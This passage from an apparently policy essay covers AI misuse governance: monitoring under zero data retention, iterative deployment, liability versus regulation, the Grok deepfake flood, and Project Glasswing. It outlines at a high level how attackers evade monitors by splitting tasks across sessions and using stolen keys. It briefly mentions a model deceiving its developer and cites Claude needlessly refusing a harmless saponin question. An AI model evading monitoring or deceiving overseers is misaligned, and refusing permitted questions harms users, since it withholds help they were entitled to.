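Monitoring can also expose people who have good reason to hide. Three Iranian propaganda teams disguised their location and registered with foreign phone numbers, but they repeatedly named their employers and roles to Claude, which helped Anthropic identify the institutions behind them. If a government got hold of such records, it could use the same method to identify an Iranian dissident who had used a chatbot to write a leaflet.

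Many banks, hospitals and law firms can't let a supplier keep their data. Some buy *zero data retention*, which means the AI company doesn't keep requests or answers after processing them. The company can still screen each request as it arrives, but it can't recognise a job that an attacker has split into innocent-looking requests. One group that attacked about 50 organisations had AI agents divide up the work and carry stolen passwords from one session to the next.

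Stolen access widens the gap. A French-speaking hacker attacked European political parties and media for a month using only stolen keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model. He mixed his requests with those of the keys' owners, so each request, viewed alone, would have seemed to come from a paying customer. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) says such theft is difficult to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour.

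The system Anthropic announced in that September post, after working on it with more than 100 customers, is meant to allow monitoring while preserving privacy. A public test version became available in November, and *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how it works. The customer stores its conversations in its own cloud account and encrypts them with its own keys. An automated monitor looks across the conversations for signs of misuse. If it finds any, it creates an alert for the customer's security team that contains neither the requests nor the answers. No employee of Anthropic or the cloud provider can read the conversations, and Anthropic doesn't use them to train its models or classifiers.

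This suits a company whose keys have been stolen or whose employee is abusing their access, because the customer is the victim and wants to know about the misuse. It doesn't help when the customer is responsible. If the dating-app studio had used such a system, it would have received the alert about its own fraud. Anthropic offers the system only to eligible organisations, which should exclude most companies like the studio.

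The arrangement also interrupts the correction cycle, because Anthropic's staff can't read the data to investigate misuse and the company has promised not to use it to retrain classifiers. This seems a fair exchange for a bank or a hospital, since the alternative under zero retention was to look at each request on its own. But if most large customers chose this arrangement, Anthropic would learn about new kinds of misuse mainly from its other users.

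### When the next model is very different

What a company learns from monitoring its models protects people in the future only if it still applies to newer models. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a company releases models often and changes little each time. He doubted that OpenAI's releases would always be so similar. In its March 2025 post, OpenAI describes what it learns from earlier models as "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

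Events in the summer of 2026 support Trager's argument. In June, GPT-5.6 Sol fell short of OpenAI's Critical level for hacking, but on September 1 OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had reached it. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The public had used GPT-5.6 for less than six weeks when OpenAI reported the first evidence of these abilities. Everything OpenAI had learned from those users came from a model it had judged incapable of such attacks.

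Some arithmetic shows why the size of the step matters. Suppose each new model multiplies the harm that a successful misuse does by g, and that what the company learned from the previous model lets it prevent a share l of the misuses that would otherwise succeed. Total harm then changes by a factor of

g × (1 − l)

If l is 40%, harm falls as long as g is below about 1.7. If a single release makes each misuse ten times as harmful, total harm rises sixfold. But if the company reaches the same level in five smaller releases and learns as much from each, total harm falls to 10 × 0.6⁵, or about 0.8 times its starting level. Iterative deployment therefore works best in small steps. The calculation understates the harm from large steps, because it assumes that the company's lessons work as well after a large change as after a small one.

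Lessons about people probably carry over to new models better than lessons about the models themselves. A scammer who rotates accounts or rents access from a reseller will do so whichever model he uses. Guru and colleagues found that the most common hacking techniques hardly changed over the year they studied, and that the typical account used 16 of them in both halves of the year. A company that has learned to recognise these habits doesn't have to start again with each release.

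The damage a misuse can do depends on the model, so lessons from earlier models can mislead. All 13,873 malicious actions in the study fitted the standard catalogue of techniques. But the most dangerous attacker, a spy group that Anthropic stopped in 2025, used about as many of these techniques as dozens of medium-risk users. It got the maximum risk score of 100 because it had an AI agent combine the techniques into a whole operation and make decisions along the way, which the catalogue doesn't cover. A monitor that only counted known techniques would have ranked the group among ordinary criminals.

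Experience can also lead a company to dismiss a risk too early. Experience with GPT-3 made influence operations look like less of a threat than OpenAI had feared. By 2026, Anthropic was describing nine such operations, some of them run by governments, although most had little reach. The earlier evidence showed only how people used GPT-3, and propagandists found later models more useful because they could run a newsroom.

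A company that doesn't know how well its lessons from earlier models apply to a very different one can still release the new model in stages, first to a few users it knows and then to more. thezvi adds that the company can move faster if it keeps the model on its own servers. OpenAI released GPT-2 in much the same way in 2019, except that it published the weights, and later described its approach as outsized caution.

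## When is it acceptable to wait for harm and then respond?

Even a careful staged release exposes some people to harm so that the company can learn to protect the rest. Scholars argued for decades about when this is acceptable for chemicals, medicines and nuclear power, and most of their arguments apply to AI too.

### Control comes early, knowledge comes late

David Collingridge described the *dilemma of control* in *The social control of technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know enough about the harm it will do to justify changing it. By the time the harm is clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. A city council in 1905 could easily have kept cars out of the centre, but nobody had yet seen the congestion they would cause. By 1960 the congestion was obvious, but many residents lived where they couldn't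 get to work without a car. *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds that by this stage a technology has supporters with an interest in keeping it.

Collingridge advised making decisions that people can reverse later, rather than relying on better prediction. He thought competition, long lead times and scale made mature technologies hard to change. Competition is clearly a problem for AI, since a company that withdraws a feature may lose customers to one that doesn't. But a model kept on a company's servers is otherwise unusually easy to control. Anthropic took Fable 5 offline in an evening, and nobody could withdraw cars from use that quickly. A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer take the model offline. Collingridge's advice therefore favours keeping a new kind of model on the company's servers at first, even if nobody can yet say what harm it might do.

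### The case for trial and error

The Berkeley political scientist Aaron Wildavsky was more optimistic about acting late. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), he distinguished *anticipation*, in which a central authority tries to predict dangers and prevent them before they do damage, from *resilience*, the capacity to cope with unexpected dangers once they appear. *Resilience vs. Anticipation* (2007) quotes his examples from medicine, in which a ban on certain drugs is anticipation and an innovative drug industry is a source of resilience.

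Wildavsky thought resilience usually works better, because people find out what is safe by taking risks and correcting their mistakes. *Carrying the Fire* quotes his name for the alternative, "trial without error", which taken strictly means that nobody may try anything until someone has shown it will do no harm. That is often impossible to show without trying it. He also questioned whether adding more safety measures makes people safer. Claude's refusal to answer the question about saponin is a small example of a safety measure that protected nobody.

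In *Searching for Safety*, Wildavsky agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) had already argued in *The Prophylactic Presidency* that if the slightest error could spread through a whole system and cause a catastrophe, people need to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover. So supporters of incremental mitigation can't cite Wildavsky against preventing a particular harm unless they also show that people could recover from it.

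Another objection to prevention concerns the *precautionary principle*, which is roughly the idea that lack of proof is no reason to put off protecting people from a danger. Its strongest form requires regulation even when nobody can show that significant harm is likely, and whoever creates the potential risk must prove that it is safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, calls this form "literally paralyzing", because every option creates some risk, including doing nothing. Suppose a company has a model that is very good at finding software flaws. The strong principle forbids releasing the model, because thieves may use it, but also forbids withholding it, because hospitals may then keep running software with flaws that the model would have found.

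Sunstein's objection doesn't apply to every kind of caution. His earlier Cato Institute article, *Paralyzing Principle*, describes a weaker kind that covers only threats of serious or irreversible damage and doesn't shift the burden of proof. Someone who accepts it can still treat pathogens more strictly than spam, but must count the harm a restriction causes as well as the harm it prevents.

### When one failure is too many

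The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) poses a strong challenge to trial and error. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back.

Nick Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Governments could try to ban the research or confiscate the glass, but the secret would get out, and among billions of people a few would want to destroy a city. He thinks civilisation survived the discovery of nuclear weapons partly because they happened to be hard to make.

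Bostrom also points out that the more damage a single attack does, the harder it can be to carry out and still threaten civilisation. If a group of five moderately skilled people could build a small nuclear bomb in a year, some cities might be destroyed, but most would probably survive, and governments could learn from the first attack. If such a group could instead spend the year making a germ that kills billions after a single release, Bostrom expects that civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years, because only one group would have to succeed.

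Some arithmetic shows how different these two kinds of harm are. Suppose a new type of fraud costs people $1 million in its first month, and banks and AI companies learn fast enough to halve the losses every month. The total is

$1 million + $500,000 + $250,000 + … = $2 million

In general, the total loss is the first month's loss divided by the fraction by which losses fall each month. If losses fell by only 10% a month, the total would be $10 million, so faster learning saves a lot of money.

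Now suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that costs $1 trillion. The expected loss is

0.01 × $1 trillion = $10 billion

or 5,000 times as much as the fraud. The speed of learning doesn't appear in this calculation because there is no second round in which to use what anyone has learned. The other 99% of the time, people learn very little, since nothing happens. A technology with a 1% chance of disaster each year has about a 90% chance of getting through ten years without one, so ten quiet years are hardly evidence that it is safe.

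The weak point of this argument is the 1%, which nobody can measure. If the chance were 2 in a million, the expected loss would be $2 million, the same as for the fraud. Anyone could justify banning almost anything by inventing a disaster large enough to outweigh its tiny probability. The calculation is therefore useful only with some evidence for the probability, such as trials of how much a model helps novices.

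Predictions based on careful calculation can also be wrong. Bostrom describes how American scientists correctly calculated during the Second World War that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. In 1954, they calculated that a new bomb would yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15. Its fallout poisoned islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. People could learn from that mistake, but a mistake about the atmosphere would have left nobody alive to learn from it.

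Bostrom leaves open whether there is a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. His general protection against one is real-time worldwide surveillance, in some cases set up before anyone has invented the technology. Sunstein's objection is convincing here, because a government with that power might use it to stay in office forever, which would also be hard to reverse. Bostrom himself says that ending technological development would amount to an existential catastrophe. His narrower proposals, such as background checks for people in some biological laboratories, are much easier to defend.

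### Rules beforehand or payment afterwards

A company that expects to pay for the damage it causes has a reason to prevent it, so waiting for harm doesn't have to mean that companies are careless until it happens. Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) compares this approach, in which victims sue after an accident, with rules that require precautions beforehand, and identifies four factors that determine which works better.

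*Knowledge* favours liability when companies understand the risks better than officials do, because each company can then choose the precautions that suit it. AI developers usually understand their own models better than officials do, though intelligence agencies may know more about foreign weapons programmes.

*Ability to pay* favours regulation if the harm could exceed what the company owns. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) studied such cases. Suppose a company worth $10 billion has a model with a 1% chance of causing the $1 trillion disaster. It can lose at most $10 billion, so its own expected loss is only $100 million. If it cares only about money, it won't spend more than that to remove the risk, although removing it would be worth $10 billion to everyone else. Even Anthropic, which investors valued at $965 billion, could not pay for the whole disaster, and it would presumably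 be worth much less afterwards.

*The chance that a company will escape a lawsuit* also favours regulation. Someone who loses her savings to a fake persona on a dating app usually doesn't know which company's model wrote the messages.

Liability is usually cheaper to administer than regulation, because courts deal only with harm that occurs, while regulators have to check every company, including the careful ones.

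Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, shows that neither regulation nor liability produces the right amount of care by itself, because regulators know too little and companies may escape paying for the harm they cause. It is often best to use both. For AI, that could mean a few fixed rules against the worst harms, while the threat of lawsuits gives companies a reason to take precautions that no official thought of.

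### Five conditions for learning from harm

These arguments suggest that waiting for harm and then responding is acceptable when each harm is small, visible, repeated and repairable, and when someone can be made to pay for the damage. The dating-app fraud meets most of these conditions, but an engineered virus meets almost none.

| Condition | Why it matters | Dating-app fraud | Engineered virus |
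|---|---|---|---|
| Small | One mistake must not outweigh everything learned from it | Yes, for most victims | No |
| Visible | Nobody can correct what nobody notices | Partly, since many victims never find out | Yes, but perhaps only after it has spread |
| Repeated | A lesson helps only if there is a next time | Yes | One release may be enough |
| Repairable | Otherwise the first victims pay permanently for other people's safety | The money is, the humiliation less so | No |
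| Someone can be made to pay | Otherwise the company has little reason to learn quickly | Sometimes | Nobody could pay enough |

The conditions aren't equally important. Better monitoring can make fraud more visible, and a new law can make someone pay for the damage, but neither can bring back the dead. If a harm is both enormous and irreparable, waiting isn't acceptable even if the harm meets the other three conditions.

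Waiting for harm is also acceptable only if the technology can be corrected afterward. Learning from a fraud may be reasonable when the model runs on a company's own servers, but not when the same fraud is committed with an open-weight model.

### Testing the conditions on Grok

The sexual images that people made with Grok are a harder case, because each one did far less harm than a pandemic would, but the person shown in it could not undo that harm.

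On December 29, 2025, X gave users a feature for altering photographs of real people, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026) reports that users could type instructions such as "remove her clothes". Grok then posted the result publicly. Interest rose sharply on December 31, after Elon Musk, who controls X and Grok's maker xAI, shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Over the next nine days Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, about 14 times as many as in the nine days before.

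The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, each estimated how many of the images were sexual. The Times published its estimate in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026). The Center's results also appear in Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

| | New York Times | Center for Countering Digital Hate |
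|---|---|---|
| Images posted | 4.4 million in nine days | 4.6 million in 11 days |
| Method | AI models classified 525,000 images, and people checked a selection | Random sample of 20,000 images |
| Counted as sexual | Women only | Men, women and children, including in swimwear |
| Estimate | At least 1.8 million (41%) | About 3 million (65%) |
| Images of children | No estimate | About 23,000, from 101 in the sample |

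The two totals differ partly because the groups counted different things. Neither shows how many of the people depicted objected, and some users were joking about themselves, as Musk was. The figure for children is based on only 101 images, so chance alone could put the true number anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. But even the lowest estimates far exceed earlier collections. Conger and colleagues compare them with one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos of real people, which held 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

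The harm was visible and repeated. By January 5, the research group AI Forensics had analysed more than 20,000 of the images. Its *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) reports that 53% showed people in minimal clothing and 2% showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger. X limited image generation to some paying users on January 8. The Center's average was roughly 270,000 sexual images a day, so acting three days earlier might have prevented about 800,000.

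Charging for the tool was also a strange way to protect people. Lawfare criticised Musk for not taking the model offline while engineers built better safeguards. On January 14, X announced that Grok's account would no longer show real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that it mostly ignored requests for bikinis after that, but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The new limits did not cover Grok's separate app and website, where people could still make sexual images in private. X had therefore reduced public misuse but left much of the misuse that outsiders couldn't count. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported on an investigation that found explicit deepfakes still on the platform.

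Regulators were much slower. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reports that Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation in January and could fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against illegal intimate images. By mid-October, it was only at the stage of deciding whether X had broken the law, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). The European Commission's investigation was still open in early December, although the worst of the flood had lasted nine days.

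### Who paid for the lesson

Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, the founder of MuslimGirl.com, says that other users had Grok alter a photograph of her in a fur coat and hijab. She says some of the pictures showed her in lingerie and one removed her hijab. According to her lawsuit, described in Bot Mutiny's *Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026), she reported the images on about January 2, but X hid them only from her. Police later advised her to make her account private. No court has yet tested these claims. If they are true, she had to withdraw from public view while X was still learning how to run its product.

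X may have benefited in the meantime. On January 6, its head of product announced the highest engagement in the company's history, though he did not mention the images. A company has little reason to hurry when it benefits from an experiment that injures other people.

X said that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it (TechSpot, *Grok generating thousands AI undressing deepfakes every hour*). In July xAI sued a man over sexualised images of adults and children (Moon, 2026, *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*). It is fair to punish the people who made such images, but Shavell's factors show why that isn't enough. Many of these users are hard to identify, and few could pay for the harm they did. The company is easy to find, has more money, and could have stopped nearly all of them by changing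 one feature.

Victims of sexual deepfakes are seeking compensation from AI companies in court. Huo (2026), in *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material*, describes new plaintiffs who say that tools from xAI, now called SpaceXAI, and Stability AI were used to make explicit images of them as children. Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports that a judge refused to pause a proposed class action by women or to move it to Texas. Class actions are important here because a single victim may not be able to afford a lawsuit against a large company. Even if the plaintiffs win, money won't remove copies of the images that strangers have saved.

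The misuse of Grok was foreseeable, even if nobody could have predicted three million images. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* notes that the first app for undressing women appeared around 2019 and that governments had been trying to limit such tools ever since. Grok had also had a "Spicy Mode" for sexual material since August 2025. It is hard to say what X learned from the harm that could justify it, although X did reduce the number of public images within two weeks. X could have discovered the scale of the misuse by offering the feature to a few thousand users first.

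Collingridge's dilemma doesn't excuse X either. His early decision-makers have control but lack knowledge, and X had both.

Companies can also fail to look for risks that they could easily find. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services every year. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three reports assessed Grok, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". She argues that Grok is part of X's service, or closely enough related to it that X had to assess it. She also cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. If both points are right, X had barely anyone to do the assessment that the law required in advance.

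### Duties before harm and after it

American states have begun to combine both kinds of duty in laws for the most powerful models. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Before harm | Large developers publish a safety framework | Large developers publish a safety framework |
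| After an incident | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days | Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Fines | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million for a first violation |

A *safety framework* is a company's account of how it will assess and limit catastrophic risks. A company can break the law by failing to publish one, even if nobody has been hurt. But neither state requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model, so the company still decides how much risk is acceptable. A company can also leave an awkward subject out of its framework, as X left Grok out of its risk reports. California tries to reduce this problem by protecting employees who report dangers.

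The length of the reporting deadline matters. If similar rules had covered Grok, and X had recognised the problem on December 31, X would have had to report it by January 3 under New York's deadline and by January 15 under California's. Most of the images did not yet exist on January 3, and X had already announced its last restrictions by January 15.

Neither law is meant for a case like Grok, because both are aimed at catastrophes. California defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, so three million separate humiliations don't count.

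These laws require reports after enormous, rare harms, although incident reports are most useful for learning when harms are small and frequent. If an AI model helps someone start an epidemic, officials will probably hear about it from hospitals before the developer reports it.

Reports about catastrophic misuse would be more useful if they covered near misses, such as a working jailbreak for pathogen advice or a serious attempt that a classifier only just stopped. Near misses happen more often than disasters, and people can learn from them without anyone being hurt. California requires some reports of this kind, for example when a model deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely, but that example is misalignment rather than misuse. For misuse, the state's definition of a reportable incident mostly covers cases in which people have already been hurt.

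Fines will probably do little to prevent harm. New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a first fine of $1 million is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue, and a ten-thousandth of the $10 billion expected loss in the example above. The fines may be enough to make companies file reports, but ordinary lawsuits will have to provide most of the financial pressure to prevent harm.

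Europe has chosen a simpler duty for sexual deepfakes by banning AI tools that undress people in images. The ban took effect in the first week of December 2026, eleven months after the flood of deepfakes. Vergnolle wonders whether regulators should have enforced the existing rules instead of adding another. They should do both, but compliance with a ban is easier to check than a risk assessment. X could argue about whether its annual report had to cover Grok, whereas anyone with a test photograph can check whether a tool still undresses people.

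## Preparing society for misuse that gets through

A ban on undressing tools can't stop someone who runs an open-weight model at home, and some misuse will get past any filter or identity check. Policy can also limit the harm from misuse, as well as restrict access to AI, so that a criminal with a capable model still finds it hard to hurt anyone.

### Aiming at harm instead of access

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides measures against AI risks into two groups. *Capability-modifying* measures, which include trained refusals, filters and restricted release, change which abilities AI systems have or who can use them. *Adaptation* takes the abilities and their spread as given and tries to reduce the damage.

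Advocates of adaptation want it to complement safeguards, not replace them. They expect safeguards to cover less over time, because training a model with a given ability keeps getting cheaper and some developers will choose not to use safeguards. Mistral, for example, has released some model weights without any so that users could test and add their own. Adaptation can also restrict honest users less. A company that removes virology knowledge from its model hinders students and doctors, whereas a laboratory supplier that screens its orders leaves them free to learn.

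Climate policy has a similar division between cutting emissions and building flood defences. Road safety is a more hopeful comparison. According to AI Resilience's *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, road deaths began to fall around 1970 even though the number of vehicles kept growing. Seat belts, crumple zones, speed limits and changing attitudes to drink-driving all helped. But people had been driving for decades by then, and society may have much less time to adapt to a dangerous AI ability, which can spread in months.

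### A phishing email from start to finish

Bernardi and colleagues describe harm from AI as a chain of five steps: someone develops a system, it spreads, someone uses it harmfully, that use causes initial harm, and further damage follows. Adaptation can break the chain at any of the last three steps. In their example, a criminal uses a model to write convincing emails to the staff of an arms manufacturer, hoping to steal secret designs and sell them to a foreign state.

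*Avoidance* makes the criminal less likely to try. The manufacturer can make its employees' names and contact details harder to find, and the police can make punishment more likely. Punishment counts as avoidance, even though it comes after a crime, because its main purpose here is to discourage further crimes.

*Defence* means preparing so that the emails fail even if he sends them. The manufacturer can train its staff, flag suspicious messages, and limit the most sensitive files to a few people, who each need a colleague's approval to open them.

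*Remedy* limits the harm after the criminal gets in. The manufacturer can keep false designs among the real ones, so that a buyer of the stolen designs can't tell which to trust. If the criminal wanted money instead, insurance or a compensation scheme could repay the victims.

These measures multiply each other's effects, since

expected loss = attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × loss per success

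Suppose swindlers send a million emails a year, 1 in 10,000 works, and each success costs the victim $20,000. The yearly loss is $2 million. If AI lets them send eight times as many emails, the loss rises to $16 million. Three measures that separately halve the number of emails, the success rate and the loss per victim would together bring it back to $2 million. If AI also made each email twice as likely to work, the same measures would leave a loss of $4 million.

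The formula makes some remedies look better than they are. A refund helps the person who lost the money, but it shifts the loss to the bank or its other customers. If the bank freezes the transfer before the swindler can withdraw the money, it prevents the loss.

The framework from Bernardi and colleagues is mainly useful for finding gaps, such as when a company trains its staff to spot phishing but has no plan for a successful attack. They do not claim that their example measures are worth the cost. Someone still has to identify each new risk, choose a response, carry it out and check whether it worked. Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as society's capacity to keep doing this, so their definition includes more forecasting than Wildavsky's. They acknowledge that the process can be slow, as it was with smoking, where governments took decades to act after the dangers were widely understood.

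### The adaptation buffer

AI policy can't take decades over each new ability. Toner calls the time available the *adaptation buffer*, the period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI but most attackers can't do it yet. In effect,

buffer = date the ability becomes widely available − date people can clearly see it coming

Developers can give defenders more time to prepare by delaying an ability's wide availability, for example by keeping a new model private or postponing the release of its weights. Researchers can also give them more time by forecasting the ability earlier. If an ability first appears in April and anyone can download it in November, defenders who notice it in April have seven months to prepare. Those who saw it coming the previous October have thirteen months, without anyone having to restrict access.

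Uplift trials are one source of early warning. When OpenAI reported that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known pathogens, Toner thought the buffer for that capability had already begun. But trusting forecasts too much can shorten the buffer. A health ministry that believed the experts who expected AI to match top virologists after 2030 would have counted on having years more to prepare than it did.

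Toner doesn't promise the buffer will be long enough. Several threats could arrive at once, or operators of critical infrastructure could be very slow to improve their security. She also warns that someone might find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would end the buffer without a new model release.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's decision to give Claude Mythos Preview only to defenders was the idea's first big test. The company's April 7 announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), lists 11 outside launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Fortune (2026) reported that roughly 40 more organisations responsible for critical software could use the model on their own systems and on open-source code. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and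 gave $4 million to open-source groups.

The model found flaws that people and older tools had missed. One, in the operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another, in the widely used video program FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The developers fixed both. By May 22, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities, and the company said that checking, reporting and repairing flaws had become harder than finding them.

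Repairs went slowly. By the same date, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects and knew of 97 that had been fixed, according to its public count, quoted by Openwall (2026), a site about open-source security. Many such projects depend on a few volunteers. Some told Anthropic they needed more time to design repairs and asked it to report flaws more slowly, according to passages from its update quoted by longform.social.

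Five months into the project, the security company VulnCheck counted 202 fixes, or 0.8% of findings. Only 9.8% of findings had reached the people who maintain the software. The rest may not all be real flaws, because people still have to check what the model reports, and 245 findings had been withdrawn. But even confirmed flaws were being fixed slowly. The count of fixes had risen by 105 in about three and a half months, or about 30 a month. At that rate, the 2,096 flaws that maintainers knew about but had not fixed would take almost six years to fix.

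That estimate is probably too gloomy. Maintainers sometimes repair a flaw without announcing it, and the count for open-source projects omits what companies such as Apple and Microsoft repaired in their own products. By November, large technology companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most servers, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports these figures from a speech by the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), who credited AI with speeding up both discovery and repair. Organisations with plenty of engineers seem to have kept up much better than volunteers. Anthropic's aid did not match volunteers' needs well, because it offered up to 25 times as much in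 free use of the model as in cash, and a maintainer still has to review the repairs the model writes.

The security expert Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called the project a fantastic piece of public relations. He objected that almost none of the flaws had been fixed, that Anthropic withheld the details, and that Mythos was no better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic has a good reason to keep an unrepaired flaw secret, but not to withhold overall figures that outsiders could check. If Schneier is right about the model, the project was still useful, but it gave defenders a shorter head start than Anthropic believed, because attackers could already have used an equally good model.

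According to Anthropic's assessment of the model, the head start over people using downloaded models lasted almost seven months, until Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4. Rival companies had caught up sooner on some tests, but their models had safeguards.

Many organisations got less time than that, or none. Few of the first partners worked in power, water, healthcare or communications. On June 2, Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, many of them in these industries, so a water company that joined then had five months. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers would probably need the most advanced tools. In October, Anthropic opened a wider programme with three levels of access for qualifying security professionals.

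A small hospital doesn't necessarily need the model. If Microsoft repairs a flaw in Windows, every hospital that installs the update benefits, which is a good reason to start with companies whose software is widely used. But each hospital has to install the update, and attackers can study it to learn what was wrong with the old version. Installing updates in a hurry is also risky. By late November, American policymakers were concerned about outages that seemed to come partly from the rush to repair flaws found by AI. For hospitals, the buffer therefore runs past the publication of the repairs, until they have safely installed them.

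### Protection whatever the source

Kapoor and Narayanan think resilience should be the main response to misuse. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that it helps wherever an attack comes from. A hospital with working backups can recover from an extortionist who used Claude, a downloaded Chinese model or no AI at all, while a restriction on Claude helps only against the first. They call nonproliferation brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint, which a breakthrough that made training much cheaper could remove.

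They cite the early internet as a precedent, when self-copying programs called worms did billions of dollars of damage and 15-year-olds brought down leading shopping sites. Companies responded by paying people to report flaws, improving browsers and operating systems, and getting better at distributing fixes. Governments didn't restrict computers. Later, programs called fuzzers searched for flaws by feeding software vast numbers of unusual inputs. They were far better at this than people, and anyone could download them, but they became mainly a defensive tool because defenders had fuller access to their own systems and could make better use of fuzzers.

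This precedent supports resilience, but the present change is less familiar than the comparison makes it look. A fuzzer finds a way to make a program fail, but a skilled person usually has to turn that failure into an attack. Mythos Preview found flaws that automated tests had missed and could also write the code to exploit them. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that AI may temporarily upset the balance between attackers and defenders, and that schools, hospitals and small government agencies are in real danger. They want organisations that can't defend themselves to get the kind of help Project Glasswing provides.

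They also admit that governments have been poor at providing resilience. Resilience requires legislators to find money, agencies to cooperate, and thousands of local bodies to act, and the American federal government is not good at this. Restricting a company is easier because the president can order it alone and the burden falls on the technology's developer. When they wrote, they could cite a letter from members of Congress asking for better coordination on hacking risks, but no resulting action.

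This is a serious weakness in their case, because they compare nonproliferation as governments would really carry it out, including abuses and leaks, to resilience as governments ought to provide it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls existing resilience efforts uneven and largely untested, but experts increasingly agree that more are needed. The 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, made societal resilience a separate priority because growing misuse had shown that prevention alone was insufficient. It also notes that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, so developers can't use the need for resilience to excuse weak safeguards.

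### The attacks of autumn 2026

On November 24, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), by three NCSC staff, describes attackers using *agentic offensive frameworks*, programs that let an AI model search a target for weaknesses and try them one after another without a person directing each step. Security staff originally built these frameworks to test their own defences.

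Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, reports that the frameworks work with cheap open models or with access bought from illegal resellers. In one case, an attacker simply told a model to find a way into a healthcare organisation in Argentina. Within 90 minutes it had found and exploited an SQL injection flaw, which lets an outsider slip commands to a website's database. The security company CrowdStrike says it is tracking dozens of groups that increasingly leave such decisions to AI. One framework, Artex, was reportedly behind a breach of the European Commission in October, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*.

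The NCSC also found that none of the weaknesses were new, and that standard good practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen, such as installing updates, removing forgotten passwords and keys, and designing networks so that being inside doesn't automatically give someone access to the rest. The frameworks also try so many things so quickly that an organisation watching its network should notice.

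These findings support Kapoor and Narayanan's view of what would work. Ordinary security could stop people who were using older models that anyone can download, but keeping Mythos Preview private could not. The attacks also fit Toner's warning about new techniques, because the frameworks made models already in circulation more dangerous.

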